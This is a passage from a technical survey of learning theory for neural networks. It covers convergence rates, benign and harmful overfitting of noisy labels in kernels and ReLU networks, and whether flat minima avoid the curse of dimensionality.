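Kohler and Krzyżak (2022), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, use the same kind of network, many small deep networks in parallel, but add a penalty on the output weights. For targets with s between 1/2 and 1, the error falls at a rate close to n^(−1/(1+d)). The exponent matches Stone's at s = 1/2 but falls short of it for larger s. With ten inputs and s = 1, it is 0.09, compared with Stone's 0.17. Kohler and Krzyżak suspected that the gap came from their proof rather than the network. Kohler's later theorem closes the gap, which supports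 their suspicion.

They also consider targets that are sums of functions of d* inputs each. With a separate group of small networks for every possible set of d* inputs, the rate becomes close to n^(−1/(1+d*)). For 100 inputs and d* = 2, there are 4,950 pairs and the exponent is about 1/3, compared with about 0.01 for the general network. The user must know that the target is a sum of functions of pairs, but not which pairs matter. The improvement therefore comes from the architecture, much as it does for Stone's additive splines. The theorem gives no reason to think that the general network would find the sum by itself.

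Drews and Kohler (2023), in *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, obtain the same rates without the penalty by limiting the number and size of the gradient steps. They call the mechanism "representation guessing" because the proof, like Kohler's, relies on some of the random starting weights already giving useful features. Width matters because it provides more guesses, but the number required is enormous. Even with one input, both theorems use at least n^10 small networks for n examples, or 10^20 for a hundred examples.

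Drews and Kohler mention one case in which overparameterisation improved a proved rate. For networks with a single input, the bound went from n^(−1/2) to n^(−2/3) under strong regularisation. Both are upper bounds, so they do not show that the smaller network learns more slowly. The better rate is no faster than Stone's for a Lipschitz function of one input.

### Neurons that move further

The kernel limit depends on dividing the network's output by √K. Dividing by K instead gives the mean-field limit, in which each neuron moves a distance that does not shrink as the network widens. Features can then change during training, so the kernel results do not apply. The known lower bounds for this regime concern training time, not sample size.

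Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove that for some Lipschitz target, the error of a two-layer network cannot fall faster than T^(−4/(d−2)) in training time T. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extend this to targets with s continuous derivatives, where s is a whole number below d/2. The limit is then

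T^(−4s/(d−2s))

Both bounds hold for any width and any number of examples, even if the network trains on the exact error over the whole input distribution.

Gradient descent can increase the average squared weight at most about in proportion to the training time T. This average limits the network's variation norm, so the norm also grows at most about in proportion to T. For some smooth functions, the squared error of a network with norm at most B cannot keep falling faster than B^(−4s/(d−2s)) as B increases. The proof gets its bound by substituting T for B. Adding neurons does not help, because the limit on the norm does not depend on how many there are.

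For s = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes at least about 100 times as long with ten inputs and 3 × 10^24 times as long with a hundred. For s = 2, the factors are about 6 and 10^12. These worst-case figures apply to continuous-time training and do not determine a learning curve's slope in n, but they do mean that more data cannot make up for limited training time on such a target.

The condition s < d/2 has the same threshold as the tangent kernel's space. Na and Yang note that functions with more than d/2 + 1 derivatives always have a finite variation norm, so this argument presents no obstacle for them. Unlike the kernel's space, the set of functions with a finite variation norm also includes some rough ones, such as a single ReLU neuron.

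Wojtowytsch and E compared the two kinds of target in experiments with noise-free labels. The error fell at about the same rate in every dimension they tried when the target had a finite variation norm, but training became much slower as the dimension rose when the target was Lipschitz without one. When they repeated the training with only 4,000 examples, the results hardly changed in 30 dimensions. In 250 dimensions, the training error on the Lipschitz target fell quickly while the error on fresh inputs went up.

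## What if the network fits noisy labels exactly?

If a network fits noisy labels exactly, its excess error may level off above zero, however much data it gets. The kernel rates for wide networks avoid this because they assume early stopping or weight decay.

This plateau is a separate matter from the slope of the learning curve. In nearest-neighbour prediction, for example, the copied label contains noise of variance σ² and comes from a point about n^(−1/d) away. For a Lipschitz target, ignoring constants,

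excess error ≈ n^(−2/d) + σ²

The first term falls more slowly as the dimension d grows, while the second is a plateau that doesn't depend on d. With σ = 0.1, the first term falls to the level of the plateau at ten examples in one dimension and at ten billion in ten dimensions. An experiment with ten input variables would therefore show only the falling error, while one with a single input variable would show almost only the plateau.

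### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to the excess error as n grows with d fixed. Overfitting is benign if the excess error falls to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. In one dimension, joining neighbouring data points with straight lines is tempered, and fitting one polynomial through all of them is catastrophic. With straight lines, the noise in the prediction at a fraction u of the way between two points has variance σ²((1−u)² + u²), which averages 2σ²/3 over the gap, so the excess error settles at 2σ²/3.

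For kernel methods, the outcome depends on how fast the eigenvalues λⱼ fall. Mallinar and colleagues use an approximate formula from statistical physics, in which each eigenfunction has a learnability

Lⱼ = λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ)

between 0 and 1. When the method interpolates, κ takes the value that makes all the Lⱼ add up to n. As n grows, the error from the target itself disappears, leaving

test error against noisy labels ≈ σ²·n/(n − ΣLⱼ²)

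If the eigenvalues fall very fast, almost every Lⱼ is close to 1 or 0, so the squares also add up to nearly n and the error becomes very large. If the eigenvalues fall very slowly, most of the total comes from a huge number of tiny Lⱼ. Their squares add up to little, so the error stays close to σ², the lowest possible value.

| Eigenvalues | Kernels of this kind | Excess error as n grows |
|---|---|---|
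| 1/(j·(log j)^p), with p > 1 | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension | Falls to 0 (benign) |
| j^(−q), with q > 1 | Laplace, ReLU tangent kernel | Settles at (q − 1)σ² (tempered) |
| j^(−log j) or faster | Gaussian | Grows without limit (catastrophic) |

For the ReLU tangent kernel on the unit sphere in d dimensions, q = d/(d−1), so the formula gives a plateau of σ²/(d−1), which is 0.11σ² with ten inputs and 0.01σ² with a hundred. Mallinar and colleagues also trained kernels on pure-noise labels. The error levelled off for the Laplace kernel and diverged for the Gaussian kernel, but a small ridge penalty made the Gaussian kernel benign.

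The formula is only approximate because it treats the eigenfunctions as random Gaussian variables. In one dimension, the Laplace kernel has q = 2, so the formula gives a plateau of σ². But the kernel's interpolant approaches straight lines between the data points, so the true plateau is 2σ²/3. The formula can also underestimate the error. Barzilai and Shamir (2023), in *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions*, prove without the Gaussian assumption that the error from noise cannot diverge quickly when the eigenvalues follow a power law with q close to 1. They could not rule out slow divergence, and in a simulation with two inputs and the kernel of a three-layer network, the error appeared to diverge.

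### Why smooth interpolants fail in fixed dimension

Several theorems show that common kernels do not overfit benignly in fixed dimension. In 2019 Rakhlin and Zhai proved that when the Laplace kernel interpolates noisy labels in any odd dimension, the error does not fall to zero as the data grows, even if the user chooses the kernel's width after seeing the data. In 2022 Buchholz covered all dimensions d, for kernels whose function spaces have smoothness between d/2 and 3d/4. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, added Gaussian and Cauchy kernels, for inputs on a regular grid. They show that adjusting the kernel's width doesn't help, because a narrow kernel limits the damage from noise but approximates the target badly between the training points.

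None of these results covers the tangent kernel, but Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) include it in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, for inputs on a sphere. They prove that for any ε > 0, the excess error is at least of order n^(−ε) once n is large enough, so interpolation has no positive rate exponent. They point out that this doesn't prove a plateau, since an error that falls like 1/log n would also satisfy the bound. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, do prove a plateau for ReLU tangent kernels of any fixed depth. Their result doesn't require an exact fit, only a training error below σ² by a fixed fraction.

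Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, show that the problem extends beyond kernels. Their theorem applies to any function that fits all the labels and is nearly as smooth as such a function can be. They measure roughness by a norm that averages the p-th power of all derivatives up to order k, with kp between d and 1.5d. A simplified version of the argument has three steps.

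1. Neighbouring training points are about n^(−1/d) apart. We can interpolate by placing a bump of about this width on each point. A bump of width r adds about r^(d−kp) to the p-th power of the norm, so n of them add up to n^(kp/d). The smoothest interpolant is no rougher than this.
2. A fixed fraction of the training points have substantial noise and are well separated from the others.
3. Consider an interpolant whose norm is at most G times the minimum. If it returned to the true function within a distance r of every noisy point, the p-th power of its norm would be at least about n·r^(d−kp). So r cannot be much smaller than G^(−p/(kp−d))·n^(−1/d).

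Each noisy label therefore causes an error of about σ² over a region of volume r^d, which is about 1/n for fixed G. There are about n such regions, so up to a constant

excess error ≥ σ²·n·r^d = σ²·G^(−pd/(kp−d))

The sample size has cancelled. More data makes each damaged region smaller but adds new regions at the same rate.

The bound weakens quickly for functions that are somewhat rougher than necessary. With ten inputs, p = 2 and k = 6, doubling G divides the bound by about a thousand. Interpolation can be benign only if the damaged regions are much smaller than 1/n, which requires the function to have very sharp spikes.

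### Interpolating at the optimal rate

Changing the weights of a local average can give it such spikes. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) average the labels within a distance h of the query point, weighting each one by (distance/h)^(−a), with a between 0 and d/2. The weight is infinite at a training input, so the method reproduces that label exactly. A short distance away, the other labels in the window outweigh it. The excess error falls at Stone's rate for any s up to 2.

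In the earlier ten-dimensional example with 52 examples in the window, one label outweighs the rest only within about h·52^(−1/a) of its own example. If a = 4, these regions fill about 0.3% of the space, ignoring constants, and add about 0.003σ² to the error. Averaging 52 labels leaves an error of 0.02σ² even without exact fitting. The condition a < d/2 keeps the error from these regions below the error from averaging.

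The window matters too. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies classification with randomly flipped labels and weights of distance^(−β), and finds benign overfitting only when β is exactly d. Distant labels dominate the average if β is smaller and there is no window, while the nearest few dominate if β is larger, much as in nearest-neighbour prediction.

Haas and colleagues instead add a spike, a very narrow kernel of height ρ, to a smooth kernel. The narrow kernel is close to zero between any two different training points, so it simply adds about ρ to the diagonal of their similarity matrix, as ridge regression does. At a new input, the narrow kernel is almost always near zero, so the prediction is close to that of ridge regression with the smooth kernel. The interpolant reaches Stone's rate up to a factor of (log n)².

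The spikes must be narrower than the smallest gap between any two training points, which is about n^(−2/d). For a million examples, the gap is 10^(−12) in one dimension and 0.06 in ten.

Haas and colleagues also apply this to a wide network by adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU. They trained 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The modified network fit the points exactly with close to the best possible test error, while the ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. The experiment shows that the idea can work, but with only 15 points in one arrangement, it isn't evidence about convergence rates.

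These methods do no better than ridge regression or ordinary local averaging, because the useful predictions come from the smooth part and the spikes only reproduce the training labels. Their convergence rates still depend on the dimension d, so fitting the labels exactly does not make the error fall faster as the sample grows.

### Why fitting noise costs less in high dimension

Training points are far apart in high dimension, so the part of the function that fits the noise need not be so irregular, as Bartlett and colleagues observe. An unmodified standard kernel can then behave like the spiked kernel.

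Suppose that n lies between the number of polynomial patterns of degree up to ℓ, written N_ℓ, and the number of degree ℓ + 1, which is close to N_(ℓ+1). The patterns up to degree ℓ have learnability close to 1 and contribute about N_ℓ to ΣLⱼ². The patterns of degree ℓ + 1 share most of the remaining total of about n, so each has a learnability of about n/N_(ℓ+1), and their squares add up to n²/N_(ℓ+1). Dividing by n gives

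excess error from noise ≈ σ²·(N_ℓ/n + n/N_(ℓ+1))

Barzilai and Shamir call the underlying effect self-regularisation. The many high-degree patterns add a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as an explicit ridge penalty would.

The table applies this formula to the pattern counts given earlier for 100 inputs.

| Examples n | Error from fitting the noise | What the kernel has learned |
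|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 0.2σ² | The average of the target |
| 100 | σ² or more | Part of the linear component |
| 700 | About 0.3σ² | The linear component |
| 5,000 | σ² or more | Part of the quadratic component |
| 29,000 | About 0.3σ² | The quadratic component |

The error from noise rises and falls repeatedly as data is added. It peaks whenever the number of examples, n, matches the number of patterns of some degree, because there are then barely enough examples to determine those patterns. In simulations by Barzilai and Shamir with the tangent kernel of a three-layer network, these peaks and valleys became more pronounced as the dimension grew.

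The plateau of σ²/(d−1) applies at a later stage, because it relies on a power law that the eigenvalues follow only at degrees comparable to d or higher. With 100 inputs (d = 100), there are more than 10^58 patterns by that degree, so no experiment will reach the plateau.

### The phase diagram

Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, work out the exact order of the error when n = d^γ and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. They describe the target by a number b, such that its degree-ℓ part has a squared size of at most about d^(−bℓ). The kernel's own space has b = 1, while b = 0 allows large components of every degree. With ℓ now the whole part of γ,

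excess error ≈ σ²·(d^(ℓ−γ) + d^(γ−ℓ−1)) + d^(−(ℓ+1)b)

The first two terms are the error due to the noise, and the last is the part of the target that the kernel has not learned. As d grows, the diagram has three regions.

- If γ is a whole number or b = 0, the error does not go to zero.
- For other values of γ, interpolation has the best possible rate if b is positive but no larger than a threshold. There is no upper limit on b when γ ≤ 0.5. Otherwise the threshold is (γ−ℓ)/ℓ in the lower half of each interval between whole numbers and (ℓ+1−γ)/(ℓ+1) in the upper half.
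- Above the threshold, the error still goes to zero, but more slowly than the best method's.

Interpolation is optimal only on targets so rough that no method does well. For example, suppose σ = 1 and there are 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, so γ = 1.5. The threshold is b = 0.5, where interpolation and the best method both have an error of order 0.1. For a target with b = 1, interpolation still has an error of order 0.1, but a well-tuned penalty reduces it to about 0.01.

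### Cheap noise and expensive signal

High dimension makes noisy labels less harmful for the same reason that it makes learning harder. When training points are far apart, each label affects predictions only in a small region around its own input. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also limits how much the network can learn about the rest of the function from a correct one.

In the example with 100 inputs, fitting the noise in 700 labels adds only about 0.3σ² to the error. But if half of the target's variance comes from quadratic terms, nearly all of that half remains as error.

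Theorems on benign overfitting in high dimension therefore need an assumption about the target as well as the noise. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the excess error goes to zero when γ is not a whole number and the target has degree at most ℓ. Those are the targets the kernel can learn from that many examples anyway.

The theorems also let the input dimension d grow with n. On a problem with fixed d, collecting more data moves the method through the peaks and valleys and eventually to the plateau.

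### Trained ReLU networks

Most of the evidence on ordinary trained networks is experimental, and it resembles the kernel results. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five inputs to learn a constant function from noisy labels (σ = 1). Early in training, the test error was close to the best possible. It began to rise when the training error fell below σ², and it settled above the best possible level even with more data. Large image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled pictures showed a similar pattern. As the amount of data grew, their test error levelled off if they fitted the labels exactly, but kept falling towards zero with early stopping.

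Early stopping can work over a wide range of training times. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that with a fixed kernel, the training time needed to fit a given fraction of the noise grows at least in proportion to the sample size n.

Proofs about interpolating networks cover narrower cases, several of which Karhadkar and colleagues review. Kornowski and colleagues studied two-layer networks that learn a constant label from data in which some labels are flipped. They found tempered overfitting with one input variable, but benign overfitting when d is at least of order n²·log n, or about seven million input variables for a thousand examples. Joshi and colleagues studied networks with one input variable that interpolate with the smallest possible weights. The overfitting is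 catastrophic under squared error but tempered under absolute error. Rare, very large errors would produce this pattern.

The theorem by Karhadkar and colleagues can also apply to ReLU networks on a bounded region, because it allows k = 1 when p is between d and 1.5d, and a ReLU network has bounded first derivatives. It would imply a plateau for any interpolating network whose gradient is nearly as small as possible in this norm. The theorem does not address whether gradient descent finds such a network.

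Park and colleagues prove that a finite two-layer network with ordinary ReLUs can overfit benignly in fixed dimension when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The spikes come from the initial weights. Almost every neuron starts active only on a cap of the sphere much narrower than the distance between training points, and the few remaining neurons have ordinary Gaussian weights. During training, the ordinary neurons learn the target and the cap neurons fit the remaining noise. If the target lies in the function space of the ordinary neurons' kernel, the excess error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2).

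With a thousand examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about 10^24 neurons and a training time of about 10^9. Only about one neuron in several hundred million would be of the ordinary kind. The accompanying experiment simulates the limiting kernel method rather than a network, using three inputs. The method's excess error fell from 0.14σ² at 250 examples to 0.0055σ² at 4,000.

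The user also has to choose the size of the caps based on n before training. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such localised neurons from an initialisation that does not depend on n. Liang, Qiao and colleagues construct flat interpolating networks on the sphere using neurons of the same shape.

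## Do flat minima avoid the dimension penalty?

Flat minima do not avoid the dimension penalty in general. A minimum is flat if the training error rises only slowly as the weights move away from it, and since the 1990s researchers have suggested that networks at such minima predict well on new data. For two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly through a ball, flatness eventually stops the network from memorising noise, but the amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Flatness helps more when the inputs have low-dimensional structure, but it does nothing to stop networks from memorising noise when the inputs lie on a sphere.

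### Why gradient descent needs flat minima

Close to a minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic. Take a direction in which its second derivative is λ, and suppose the weights are a distance z from the minimum along that direction. The gradient there is λz, so one step of size η replaces z with

z − ηλz = (1 − ηλ)·z

If λ is between 0 and 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1 and the distance does not grow. If λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature in any direction is at most 2/η. That curvature is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The limit is about 2.2 for a step size of 0.9 and 200 for a step size of 0.01.

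This argument shows where gradient descent could stay, but doesn't predict where it will go. The link to real training is partly empirical. In 2020 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime they called the edge of stability. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues therefore don't require training to have converged. Their theorems cover every setting of the weights with curvature at most 2/η, whether or not it is a minimum. Below, "flat network" means a network with any such setting of the weights.

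### From curvature to a weighted norm

Curvature is a property of the weights, while prediction error is a property of the function. Liang, Qiao and colleagues connect the two with an inequality that builds on earlier work on networks that interpolate. They define the loss as half the mean squared training error. Its Hessian is then the sum of two parts. One depends on the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, and the other is proportional to the training residuals. The first part gives the inequality its form:

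1. The top eigenvalue of this part is at least the squared length of the average gradient over the training examples.
2. Suppose that a neuron with input weights w and output weight v fires on a share p of the examples. Let e be the average distance of those examples past the neuron's boundary, and let m be the distance of their mean from the origin. The neuron's output weight adds (‖w‖·p·e)² to the squared length, and its input weights and bias add v²p²(1 + m²).
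3. Since a² + b² is at least 2ab, the neuron adds at least 2·|v|·‖w‖·p²·e·√(1 + m²).

The product |v|·‖w‖ is the neuron's share of the ordinary variation norm, which simply adds up these products. Flatness limits a weighted version of that norm, in which each product is multiplied by

g = p²·e·√(1 + m²)

or by the same quantity for the other side of the boundary, if that is smaller. When all inputs lie within a distance R of the origin, the full inequality for a flat network is

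weighted norm ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + (R + 1)·(root mean square of the training residuals)

A larger step size thus forces the network towards a simpler function. The weighted norm also has an advantage over raw curvature because it stays the same when we double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weight. This rescaling changes the curvature but not the function.

The weak point is the factor p², which makes the penalty on large weights heavy for a neuron that fires on half the examples but almost zero for one that fires on only 1 in 1,000.

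### Neurons near the edge are almost free

For inputs spread evenly through the unit ball, g depends only on t, the distance from the centre to the neuron's boundary. The neuron fires on a cap of depth 1 − t. The cap is about √(1 − t) wide in each of the other d − 1 directions, so p is proportional to (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). The average distance past the boundary is proportional to 1 − t. Multiplying p² by this distance gives a weight of order

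(1 − |t|)^(d+2)

which Liang, Qiao and colleagues adopt as the weight function. At t = 0.9 it equals 0.001 in one dimension and 10^(−12) in ten, compared with 1 for a boundary through the centre.

Caps near the edge also contain very few examples when d is large. Out of 512 random examples, a neuron whose boundary is 0.8 from the centre fires on an average of about 27 in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. Yet half the inputs in the ten-dimensional ball lie more than 0.93 from the centre. If we aim a neuron at one of the 512 examples and put its boundary just short of it, the neuron will fire on that example alone in about nine cases out of ten. A network can therefore use a separate neuron to fit each of most labels, and so memorise the noise with almost no increase in curvature.

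### How fast flat networks learn

Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove two bounds for this setting. The first is a guarantee. If the target's weighted norm is no larger than flatness allows, the squared error of a flat network falls at least as fast as n^(−a), up to logarithms, with

a = (d + 3)/(2d² + 6d + 3)

The second result is that, when d is at least 2, no method can guarantee an exponent above 2/(d + 1) over the class of bounded functions with a bounded weighted norm.

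| Inputs d | Guaranteed exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Highest possible exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.217 | 24 times | 0.667 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 0.096 | 1,300 times | 0.333 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.049 | 1.2 million times | 0.182 | 45 times |

Both exponents shrink towards zero as d grows, so there is a dimension penalty whichever bound is closer to the truth. Stone's formula gives the exponent 2/(d + 1) when the smoothness is d/(d − 1), which is about 1.1 for ten inputs. Lipschitz functions have smoothness 1, so by this measure the functions that flatness permits are about as hard to learn as arbitrary Lipschitz functions.

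The two bounds are still far apart. For ten inputs, halving the error could take anywhere from 45 times as much data to more than a million times as much. The proof of the guarantee suggests that much of this gap comes from the guarantee being loose. The proof splits the ball into a core and an outer shell of thickness ε. A neuron whose boundary crosses the core has a weight of at least ε^(d+2), so within the core the ordinary variation norm is at most about ε^(−(d+2)), and known results bound the error. In the shell, the proof assumes that the error is as large as the size of the functions permits. Balancing the two parts gives the exponent a and an ε of order n^(−a). With ten inputs and a million examples, and ignoring constants, ε is about 0.5. The shell then contains 99.9% of the ball, so the theorem gives almost no information about the error.

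### The hard functions

The proof of the limit builds functions out of the nearly free neurons. It has four steps.

1. Choose a small ε and place disjoint caps of depth ε² around the surface of the ball. Each cap is about ε wide, so there is room for about ε^(−(d−1)) of them.
2. Put one neuron on each cap, with its boundary at a distance 1 − ε² from the centre, and scale it to reach a height of 1 at the surface. This takes a product |v|·‖w‖ of ε^(−2). Multiplied by the weight ε^(2d+4), it adds only ε^(2d+2) to the weighted norm.
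3. Let each neuron point either up or down. The caps together fill a share of the ball of order ε², so two functions that disagree on a fixed fraction of the caps are a squared distance of about ε² apart. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma supplies a list of such functions whose logarithm is of order ε^(−(d−1)).
4. By Fano's inequality, no method can reliably pick the true function from this list if n·ε²/σ² is below a small multiple of ε^(−(d−1)). The largest ε that satisfies this is of order (σ²/n)^(1/(d+1)), which makes the squared error at least of order (σ²/n)^(2/(d+1)).

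In the proof of Stone's theorem, the bumps must get lower as they get narrower, because the class limits their derivatives. Here they keep their full height and only move closer to the edge, which is also why removing the noise doesn't help. At the critical ε with σ = 1, each cap contains about one example on average, so a sizeable fraction of the caps contain none, and even perfect labels can't be used to infer the direction of the neurons there. Liang, Qiao and colleagues prove that the exponent for noise-free labels is again at most 2/(d + 1).

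Ignoring constants, with ten inputs, a million examples and σ = 1, ε is about 0.28 and the function has about 80,000 neurons. Its ordinary variation norm is about a million, so weight decay, which in effect limits that norm, would exclude it. Its weighted norm is less than one ten-millionth. A function so far below the limit on the weighted norm is unlikely to be the hardest in the class, and a better construction might lower the highest possible exponent further.

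### Neural shattering

Liang, Qiao and colleagues found neurons of this kind in trained networks and called the phenomenon neural shattering, because the neurons' boundaries cut the data set into small pieces. In their ten-input experiment, plain gradient descent had an error of 1.105, and weight decay reduced it to 0.055. Without weight decay, the largest curvature oscillated around 2.2, as edge-of-stability theory predicts. The neurons ended up firing on at most 10% of the 512 examples, and their weights stayed large. With weight decay, every neuron stayed active and the weights remained small.

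The run with weight decay also used a smaller step size, which raised its curvature limit to 200, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness. A more informative experiment, with five inputs, varied the step size but kept the product of step size and number of epochs at 10,000, so that every network trained for about the same effective time. As the step size grew, more neurons fired on only a small subset of the data, and the weights of those that remained active increased. This is possible because, under the formula for g, a network can satisfy a tighter curvature limit by reducing p without reducing its weights.

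Shattering also increased with dimension. In networks of 1,024 neurons trained with a step size of 0.5, the share of neurons that survived training rose from zero with one input to as much as 65% with six.

In a 50-dimensional comparison by Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, the network trained on a sphere memorised its labels and the one trained on 20 lines did not. On the sphere, most neurons fired on less than 10% of the examples, and many of these had large weights. On the lines, many neurons fired on between 10% and 40% of the examples and had moderate weights. These measurements are consistent with the theory's description of the inside of a memorising network.

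These results imply that flatness fails to prevent memorisation, but not that it causes it. Plain gradient descent with small steps, which allow sharp minima, also learned slowly in the learning-curve experiments with five inputs.

### A worst-case theorem and a linear target

The lower bound concerns the hardest functions in a class, which here involve 80,000 spikes, whereas the target in the experiments was linear. Every linear function has a weighted norm of zero, and least squares learns this target at the rate 1/n. The lower bound therefore cannot by itself explain why a network does badly on the linear target.

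Liang, Qiao and colleagues describe an exponential separation between flat solutions and solutions with small weights, but they compare two classes of targets, one with a bounded weighted norm and the other with a bounded ordinary norm. They do not compare two training methods on the same target. Their minimax bound applies to every method, so weight decay would do no better on the spiky functions.

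At the critical ε, about n^((d−1)/(d+1)) caps contain roughly one example each. We can take a network that computes the linear target exactly and add one neuron on each cap that contains a single example, scaled to fit the noise in that example's label. Each new neuron fires on only one of the n examples, so it adds very little curvature, and the network is still flat for a moderate step size. But it now fits the noise in a fraction of the labels of order n^(−2/(d+1)), and its squared distance from the target at the training inputs is about σ²·n^(−2/(d+1)). Flatness therefore cannot guarantee a better exponent than 2/(d + 1) for the error at the training inputs, even when the target is linear.

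No theorem here establishes whether gradient descent reaches such a network rather than some other flat one. The activation measurements are the only evidence that it does.

The guarantee bounds the error only at the training inputs, and it assumes that the network fits every label at least as well as the true function does. Liang, Qiao and colleagues call this assumption mild because overparameterised networks can easily satisfy it. Networks that memorise the labels do, but a good estimate of f would usually violate it. An estimate that differs slightly from f is further than f from about half of the labels, since the noise is equally likely to fall on either side. The theorem therefore applies mainly to networks whose predictions are shifted from f towards the noisy label at every training example.

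Another theorem in the same paper mostly avoids this problem. For bounded labels, it limits the gap between the training and test errors of any bounded flat network to about n^(−1/(2d+2)). If a flat network's average training error is no higher than that of the true function, which is about σ², its test error is at most about σ² plus this gap. Its excess error on fresh inputs is therefore at most of order n^(−1/(2d+2)). This bound needs no condition on individual labels, and its exponent for ten inputs is 0.045, barely below the 0.049 in the table.

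The calculation still simplifies by using the weight function for the whole ball, whereas the curvature of a real network depends on the sample. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues account for this difference. A weight estimated from n examples is reliable only to within about n^(−1/2), so their proof cannot use smaller weights, and the exponent becomes 1/(2d + 4), or 0.042 for ten inputs.

### The case of one input

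Flatness works much better with a single input variable. Each neuron then fires on every example to one side of its boundary. Isolating an example in the middle of the data takes several neurons that cancel one another elsewhere. Each of these neurons fires on a large share of the examples, so flatness limits their weights. A neuron can fire on just one example only if that example is at either end of the data.

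In 2024 Dan Qiao, Yu-Xiang Wang and three co-authors proved that flat networks with one input reach the rate n^(−4/5) on any interval strictly inside the range of the data. The target functions have slopes of bounded total variation, and no method can achieve a faster rate on this class. The exponent matches Stone's for s = 2 and d = 1.

When Liang, Qiao and colleagues include the ends of the interval as well as the interior, they can guarantee an exponent of only 4/11, or 0.36. They also show that no method can guarantee more than 1/2 over the class of functions with a bounded weighted norm. So the neurons near the edge, which the norm barely penalises, do some harm even in one dimension. They do far more in high dimension, because almost all of the data is near the edge.

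The one-input result also depends on squared error. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, study classification with the logistic loss, which flattens as predictions become more confident. For any set of labels on n evenly spaced inputs, they construct a network that classifies every example as labelled with confidence γ and has a curvature of order (n²γ + 1)·e^(−γ). With 100 examples and γ = 30, that is about 3 × 10^(−8). Under squared error, by contrast, every one-input network that interpolates noisy labels is sharp. Qiao and Wang acknowledge that their results describe flat solutions in general and do not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the ones in question, a limitation that applies to all of these papers.

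### Which data can a network shatter?

The ball is only one arrangement of inputs. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues argue that the benefit of flatness depends on how easily neurons can split the data into small separate groups, a property they call data shatterability.

Their proofs use half-space depth, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any hyperplane through a point. Depth is about one half in the middle of a symmetric cloud and near zero at its edge. If a neuron's boundary passes through a point of depth T, the neuron fires on at least a share T of the data, so flatness limits the size of its weights. The gap between training and test error is then at most the share of inputs with depth below T plus a term for the complexity of the function in the deeper region. Choosing T to minimise this sum gives the bound.

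On a sphere every point has a depth of zero, and flatness loses all its force. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that for any labels of size at most D on n distinct points of the sphere, a network with at most n neurons fits every label exactly with a curvature of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

The construction gives each example a neuron that fires only on that example. If the neuron's output weight is 1 or −1 and its activation equals the size of the label y, the squared length of the gradient at that example is y² + 2. This is divided by n because only one of the n examples contributes to it, so more data makes the network flatter. The 1 in the bound comes from the constant β. With 512 labels of size up to 3, the curvature is at most 1.02, so gradient descent could remain at this memorising network with any step size up to about 1.9.

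This construction needs biases. Without them, every neuron's boundary passes through the centre of the sphere and the neuron fires on about half of the inputs, so it cannot isolate individual inputs. For networks without biases and inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the gap between training and test error falls roughly like n^(−1/4), an exponent that doesn't depend on the dimension.

Input distributions can vary continuously between the ball and the sphere. In the experiments described earlier, the probability that an input lies within e of the surface was e^α, so a smaller α puts more inputs near the surface. For five input variables, the guaranteed exponent of the gap rises from 0.01 at α = 0.1 to 0.14 at α = 5, and the limit from the matching lower bound rises from 0.05 to 0.71. The measured slopes also became steeper as α increased.

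Low-dimensional structure also helps. If the inputs are spread evenly over several m-dimensional balls, each in its own flat subspace, the gap falls like n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever d is. For straight lines, m = 1 and the gap falls like n^(−1/6). A single neuron can cut a line only once, so it can isolate only the examples at the line's ends. Twenty lines have 40 ends, however many examples they contain.

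This is adaptation to the data rather than an escape from the curse, because the exponent still shrinks as m grows. The bound is also very weak at realistic sample sizes. It contains the factor J^(4/m), where J is the number of pieces, and this factor is 160,000 for 20 lines. If we ignore the other constants, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10^31. The experiments on 20 lines therefore can't confirm the rate, though they do support the picture of limited shattering.

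Real data has this structure only approximately. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues found that a network's errors on images of handwritten digits were larger at points of low half-space depth, as expected from the theory.

### The flattest interpolators

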